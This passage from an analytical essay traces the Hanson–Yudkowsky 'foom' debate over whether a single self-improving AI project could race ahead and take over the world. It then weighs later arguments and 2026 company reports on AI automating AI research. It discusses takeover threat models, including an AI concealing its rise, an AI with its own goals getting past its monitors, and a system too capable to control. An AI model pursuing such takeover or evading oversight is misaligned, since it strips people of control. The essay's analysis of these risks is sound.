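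Yudkowsky agreed that the vast majority of AIs would not take off, but he cited Microsoft and Google as evidence that no universal law rules out growth that suddenly accelerates. He also thought economies slow down largely because of bad incentives, bureaucracy and regulation, which a single mind would not have. Hanson answered that people make the easiest improvements first, so returns diminish even without bureaucracy.

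In "What Core Argument?", near the end of the exchange, Hanson asked how much an AI would have to grow to take over the world. He put the world's population at roughly ten billion, so the AI would have to become about ten billion times as capable as one person, and it would presumably start out less capable than one person. Yudkowsky imagined a longer path than Hanson supposed, with some years of work to reach a critical point, then a hundredfold to millionfold improvement that would bring molecular nanotechnology, and further growth after that. He thought an AI could gain at least a thousandfold on the thinking part of science just by avoiding human failings such as chasing red herrings and clinging to silly ideas. Hanson replied that he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car, so noticing a flaw in something doesn't mean knowing how to build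 it.

This reflected a disagreement about lumpiness, meaning whether progress comes from a few large advances or many small ones. Hanson stressed that a mind consists of content as well as architecture, and he saw no argument that an AI could quickly find many powerful improvements to its architecture. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was mostly architecture, and that architecture depended mostly on deep insights. If he was right, a small team might find enough of them to get far ahead, but if minds need thousands of small contributions, as Hanson believed most tools do, the team would face the same problem as UberTool.

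### When to trust the record

Hanson kept asking for evidence from the past, but Yudkowsky doubted that it existed. In "The Weak Inside View" (18 November), he distinguished three situations. Engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket because they understand each part precisely. People are usually too optimistic about ordinary projects, so they do better to take the outside view and check how long similar projects took. But when the underlying causes change, people will only argue about which cases count as similar. At best, they can then think through the causes and draw rough conclusions where the evidence is very lopsided.

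His example was again the steady improvement of chips. Because the human engineers who produced it thought at a constant speed, the record fits equally well with chips improving per calendar year or per year of thought. The two hypotheses lead to different predictions only if someone replaces the engineers with minds a million times as fast, and he thought it obvious that progress would then speed up.

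Hanson rejected the choice between surface resemblance and deep causes. The next day, in "Abstraction, Not Analogy", he argued that every comparison leaves out some details, and that which ones matter depends on the purpose. A hammer's colour doesn't affect its weight in a toolbox, but it matters if you want to hang the hammer on a wall. Thousands of economists had spent decades testing their ideas about growth and innovation, and Hanson wanted to see Yudkowsky's new ideas about optimization work on familiar problems before trusting them with an unfamiliar one.

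Hanson had already tried to test Yudkowsky's theory in "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism" (June 2008). He argued that if changes to the optimizer matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did, but the three jumps look similar in size in the data. The theory also seemed to credit writing with the rise of farming, though few early farmers could write and what was written did not help them much. Hanson concluded that the mere ability to change its own design need not give an AI the wisdom to change it usefully.

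Yudkowsky felt that Hanson had overinterpreted him. He was trying to measure how fast a process finds better designs, and population may be a poor guide to that. For example, a new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but needs 10% more energy may replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves. Hanson said that if these ideas could not be connected to the historical record, he hoped Yudkowsky had other data to connect them to.

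Yudkowsky then asked whether Hanson's own models would pass the same test. Hanson had offered his 1998 paper on economic growth with machine workers as the right sort of approach. Yudkowsky found that the machines in it became cheaper but never faster than people, and asked how many new assumptions a model could contain before Hanson called it untested. Hanson answered that simple growth models use one number for the total quantity of labour, which already includes how fast each worker thinks. Yudkowsky thought this left out something important, because a hundred times as many researchers do not achieve what the original group would in a hundred times as many years.

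He seems right that we cannot infer from old data what much faster minds would do. But his own rule allows only rough conclusions that have much more support than their alternatives. The claim that faster researchers would mean faster progress fits that rule much better than the claim that one project would keep the gains. Hanson was also unsure that the past record would hold, and gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the next jump would break the pattern of the earlier ones.

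### Where they ended up

Yudkowsky listed his conclusions on 11 December in "What I Think, If Not Why". He still expected an AI to become able to keep improving itself strongly by the time it was slightly smarter than a human, and he thought a small group of programmers could get it to that point. He said his argument would hold just as well if the AI's rise took two years instead of a week. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed such an AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

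Hanson still thought that the feedback would have to be much stronger than everything working against it, and that nobody had shown it would be. He did allow that a group could take a sudden lead and gain enormous wealth if it made the last breakthrough in brain emulation when computers were already far cheaper than human wages. Yudkowsky accepted that nanotechnology might develop gradually across many countries, but he still predicted a runaway winner in AI.

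Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the same themes in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, and the transcript became part of the e-book. When the book came out, a writer at Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson, expecting that superintelligence, if it was possible at all, would arrive gradually and in many places. But the writer was surprised that Hanson had so readily granted that superintelligence was plausible.

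## The argument after 2008, as AI companies began to build AI with AI

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book mostly about how people might control machines far more capable than themselves. Bostrom thought a machine of roughly human ability would probably take between minutes and a few years to become vastly more capable. He expected one project to end up ruling the world unless projects had collaborated widely beforehand. Hanson replied in *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), where he asked the UberTool question again but left out the company.

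Bostrom's book has a graph in which the project's ability climbs past two flat lines, one for a single person with today's technology and one for all of humanity. Hanson objected to drawing these lines flat. A person's technology includes all the software on sale, so the lines stay flat only if the project shares nothing and everyone else's tools hardly improve. But the rest of the world also uses its software to write better software. If this feedback is nearly as strong outside the project as inside, everyone speeds up and the project's lead grows little. The project could keep its advances to itself, but then it would lose the revenue that other teams get from selling theirs.

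Hanson did not see how a small project could be better at inventing in general. He compared the project Bostrom described to a medieval blacksmith who builds an entire industry alone and then shows it off in the town square. Hanson pictured a mind as a large set of modules, each good at particular tasks. To out-invent the world in many fields, a system would need better versions of thousands of these modules, which he thought was far beyond a project the size of those that built the first atomic bombs or rockets. As an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another.

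A reader answered that big changes often come from a new way of looking at things that already exist. Malcolm McLean, for example, reorganised world trade around the shipping container without inventing ships, trucks or ports. The container shows that one simple idea can be worth a great deal, but it also needed new cranes, ships and docks, and other shipping lines soon had containers too.

Some of Hanson's post has aged badly. He wrote that people were bad at making software that makes software, and that machines might rival human abilities in centuries. His question about the single project doesn't depend on either claim, since the project's rivals can also use AI to write software.

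### The evidence about lumps

Hanson's view depends on progress coming in many small steps, and he gave his evidence for this in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). Suppose human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it will come from one big discovery that could happen at any time, the chance is 0.5% every year, including next year, and Hanson agreed that this would be a reason to prepare now. If it needs a long series of small advances, it might arrive within 20 years of the expected date, and anyone who knows that most of the work remains can rule out next year.

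Hanson's most concrete measure was citations. In every academic field, the few most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations. He also recalled a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement. He granted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a big jump, but thought computing had produced similar jumps for 70 years.

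Citations may be a poor guide to what a discovery can do, and Hanson admitted that fields might differ in some more fundamental way that citations do not measure. He said he could change his mind if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system, especially evidence that human brains have an importantly different architecture from those of other primates.

By May 2022 large neural networks were doing well on a wide range of tasks, and Hanson reconsidered the question in *Foom Update*. He noted that the new systems had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement" and that the best system was not much better than the second or third. He called this weak evidence because he thought advanced AI was still a long way off. AI companies now use AI in much of their research, so his observation about self-improvement is out of date, but the leading models are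 still close in ability.

Later that year, in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Hanson suggested that better ways of spreading innovations caused the historical jumps in growth. Natural selection spread useful changes through reproduction, and culture let people copy each other's better habits. Farming may have joined scattered populations into one network of travel, trade and conquest, and industry may have grown out of networks of European scientists who shared techniques. He was much less sure about farming and industry than about the older jumps. If he is right, UberTool's secrecy would hold back the spread of innovations that made earlier economies grow faster.

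### One mind or a whole society

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, debated Hanson for two hours in 2024 and afterwards used this theory to argue against him. He argued that if growth depends on how fast improvements spread, a single large AI has an enormous advantage, because one part of it can pass an improvement to another in less than a millisecond, without the improvement leaving the company. This is a good reply about how fast improvements can be copied. But Hanson thinks small improvements mostly come from people who use something in many different settings, and a thousand copies of an AI in one building do not automatically encounter those settings.

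Shapira thinks intelligence is a single quantity that can rise far above the human level in one mind, while Hanson thinks humans outdid other apes largely because they were better at copying one another. Shapira's counterexample is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone, without the books and shared games that seem to explain human skill. But chess has fixed rules and unlimited practice games, so AlphaZero is weaker evidence about work that depends on feedback from the outside world.

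Hanson put the chance of doom below 1%, partly because the foom story needs several assumptions to be true at once. Shapira counted seven. If each independently has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all seven are true is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. Shapira objected that the assumptions are not independent, since an AI that had improved by orders of magnitude and had its own goals would probably also get past the people monitoring it. If the first assumption has a 50% chance and each of the others has an 80% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance of all seven is about 13%.

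Hanson (2023) had similarly argued in *What are reasonable AI fears* that very lumpy advances are rare, as are technologies that improve abilities broadly and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. One reader replied that lumpiness and broad improvement might well come together, because a system that could improve itself would progress quickly.

Steven Byrnes defends something closer to Yudkowsky's original scenario in *Foom and Doom 1* (2025). He says that most AI safety researchers now consider that scenario between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". He doesn't expect large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, to become superintelligent, but he expects someone to find a different and much more powerful kind of AI. A small group that found it might get far ahead of companies that had spent their money on language models.

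Sceptics ask why nobody has made the discovery already, with so much profit at stake. Byrnes concedes that such late discoveries are rare, but mentions wheeled suitcases as a good idea people could have had much earlier. The example makes a late discovery believable, but it does not show how the discoverer would stay ahead, since anyone who sees a wheeled suitcase can copy it. One researcher who replied to Byrnes expected a takeoff lasting from six months to a few years, and thought computing power was likely to be a key driver of progress.

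Byrnes's prediction depends on a kind of AI that does not exist yet, so the record of today's companies is little help in judging whether he is right. That record is more relevant to Hanson's question, but Hanson now writes less about takeoff. His posts in autumn 2026 are mostly about cultural drift, and the latest with AI in its title is "Don't Other AIs" (Hanson 2026). He had already suggested in the 2023 essay that people treat AIs as outsiders partly from prejudice. In Info-Tech's *Our Guest Robin Hanson Discusses*, he argues that we should think of AIs as our descendants, and that humanity's greatest risk is losing its ability to evolve culturally.

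Hanson's forecast has changed less than AI has. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and he told Shapira that it could still take a hundred years. He based this on how slowly machines were taking over human jobs. His forecast is hard to reconcile with what AI companies reported in 2026 about their own work, but he could be wrong about the date and still be right that no single project will get far ahead of the rest.

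### A self-improvement company that investors funded

GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* announces an investment similar to the one Hanson imagined, although it doesn't mention UberTool. GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, co-led a $650 million funding round for Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up headed by Richard Socher, at a valuation of $4.65 billion. The company is building AI that runs experiments, writes its own tests and rewrites its own code. It is starting with AI research and, once that works, plans to turn to fields such as drugs, batteries and fusion, much as UberTool planned to perfect its tools before entering other industries.

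GV does not name a product, give a date for a first sale, or say what the company will keep secret. At least some of the groundwork is public, because four of the company's employees and one of its founders, Jeff Clune, helped write a published paper on a program that modifies its own code.

The funding does not show that investors expect a takeover. If a takeover would bring the company's owners $50 trillion, the prize used earlier for UberTool, and every other outcome would be worth nothing, a valuation of $4.65 billion would be fair at odds of about one in 11,000. The same valuation would be fair to an investor who ignored the possibility of a takeover and gave the company one chance in eleven of becoming an ordinary business worth $50 billion.

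### How strong the loop has become

Engelbart's tools left the thinking to people, but AI companies' tools now do much of it. Infobae's "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September..." (October 2026) drew on a securities filing by Anthropic, a leading AI company. It reported that Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that the amount of code contributed per engineer each day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

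In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026". METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Code per engineer had grown more than 45-fold while the pace of progress had roughly doubled, which suggests that a shortage of code was not the main limit on research.

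A doubling is still much more than the 0.5% that Yudkowsky's hypothetical company gained. But it does not show whether k is above 1, because progress could settle at twice its old speed or the resulting models could double that speed again. A doubling over a year or so is also far slower than foom in the original sense. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's definition, a local rise that takes "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", though he also allowed for a slower one.

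Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported a weaker effect. It found no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and Google attributed one unusually strong model to more computing power and investment. A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" (November 2026). Google's October report is better evidence than a remark in an interview because it used an internal index of capability, but the effect may have grown since then.

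Some people doubt that even a complete loop would lead to superintelligence. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be enough to produce it in every field. METR's estimate is compatible with this because it covers well-specified tasks, and much valuable work is hard to specify. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) grants in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030.

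### What the companies sell and what they keep

Unlike UberTool, AI companies sell their tools. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes coding agents, programs that can write software with little supervision, as both an enormous source of income and the technology that is speeding up AI research. Selling them brings in money for chips and lets a company learn from many users, so it avoids two of the disadvantages of isolation that Hanson and his readers pointed out. But its customers benefit from the tools too.

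The companies do hold some things back. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. This is fairly close to UberTool's secrecy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026), announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. But it also planned, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. A company trying to use its AI to improve its AI as fast as possible would be unlikely to choose that delay.

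No company seems to have a long lead among the models that the public can see. In *Common AI Narratives are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) counted four changes at the top of a ranking in four weeks of late 2025, and wrote that no company had shown it could turn a lead into faster progress. METR's later finding compares Anthropic with its own past, so it does not refute Naam's claim. According to Second Thoughts, insiders widely agreed in early 2026 that Anthropic was ahead in the areas that mattered. By October 2026, a Google model had taken first place in one independent index, Artificial Analysis reported in "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...".

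Models that anyone can download are not far behind the best closed models available to the public. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. In "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026), Epoch AI found a wider gap in cybersecurity. Neither comparison includes unreleased models that companies use internally, so the leaders' advantage may be larger.

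The close rivalry between AI companies fits Hanson's expectations better than Yudkowsky's. So does the companies' dependence on outside money and other firms' chip factories. The evidence for Yudkowsky is that AI has begun to do AI research itself. He expected this to make an AI project less dependent on outsiders than Engelbart was.

### Faster progress that everyone shares

Suppose one company is three months ahead of another, measured in months of progress at their original speed. If AI doubles the speed of both, each makes 24 months of progress in the next year. The leader is still three months of progress ahead, but its rival can now cover that distance in six weeks. If AI doubles only the leader's speed, the leader makes 24 months of progress while its rival makes 12, and the gap grows from 3 months to 15. A local takeoff needs a gap that keeps growing like this, and METR's estimate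 cannot show one because it covers a single company.

Forecasts of an "intelligence explosion" often leave open whether one company or several would get there first. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that such an explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Both forecasts could come true with several companies arriving at about the same time.

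Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is more worried about the next year. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he puts the chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within twelve months at one in three, if nothing slows progress down. He wants AI companies to pause work on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal the superintelligence while it is still being developed. If theft is that easy, leaks would make it hard for one team to keep its lead, as Hanson expected. But Christiano also thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become too capable for people to compete with or control. In that case, isolation would handicap an AI much less than Hanson thought it would handicap UberTool.
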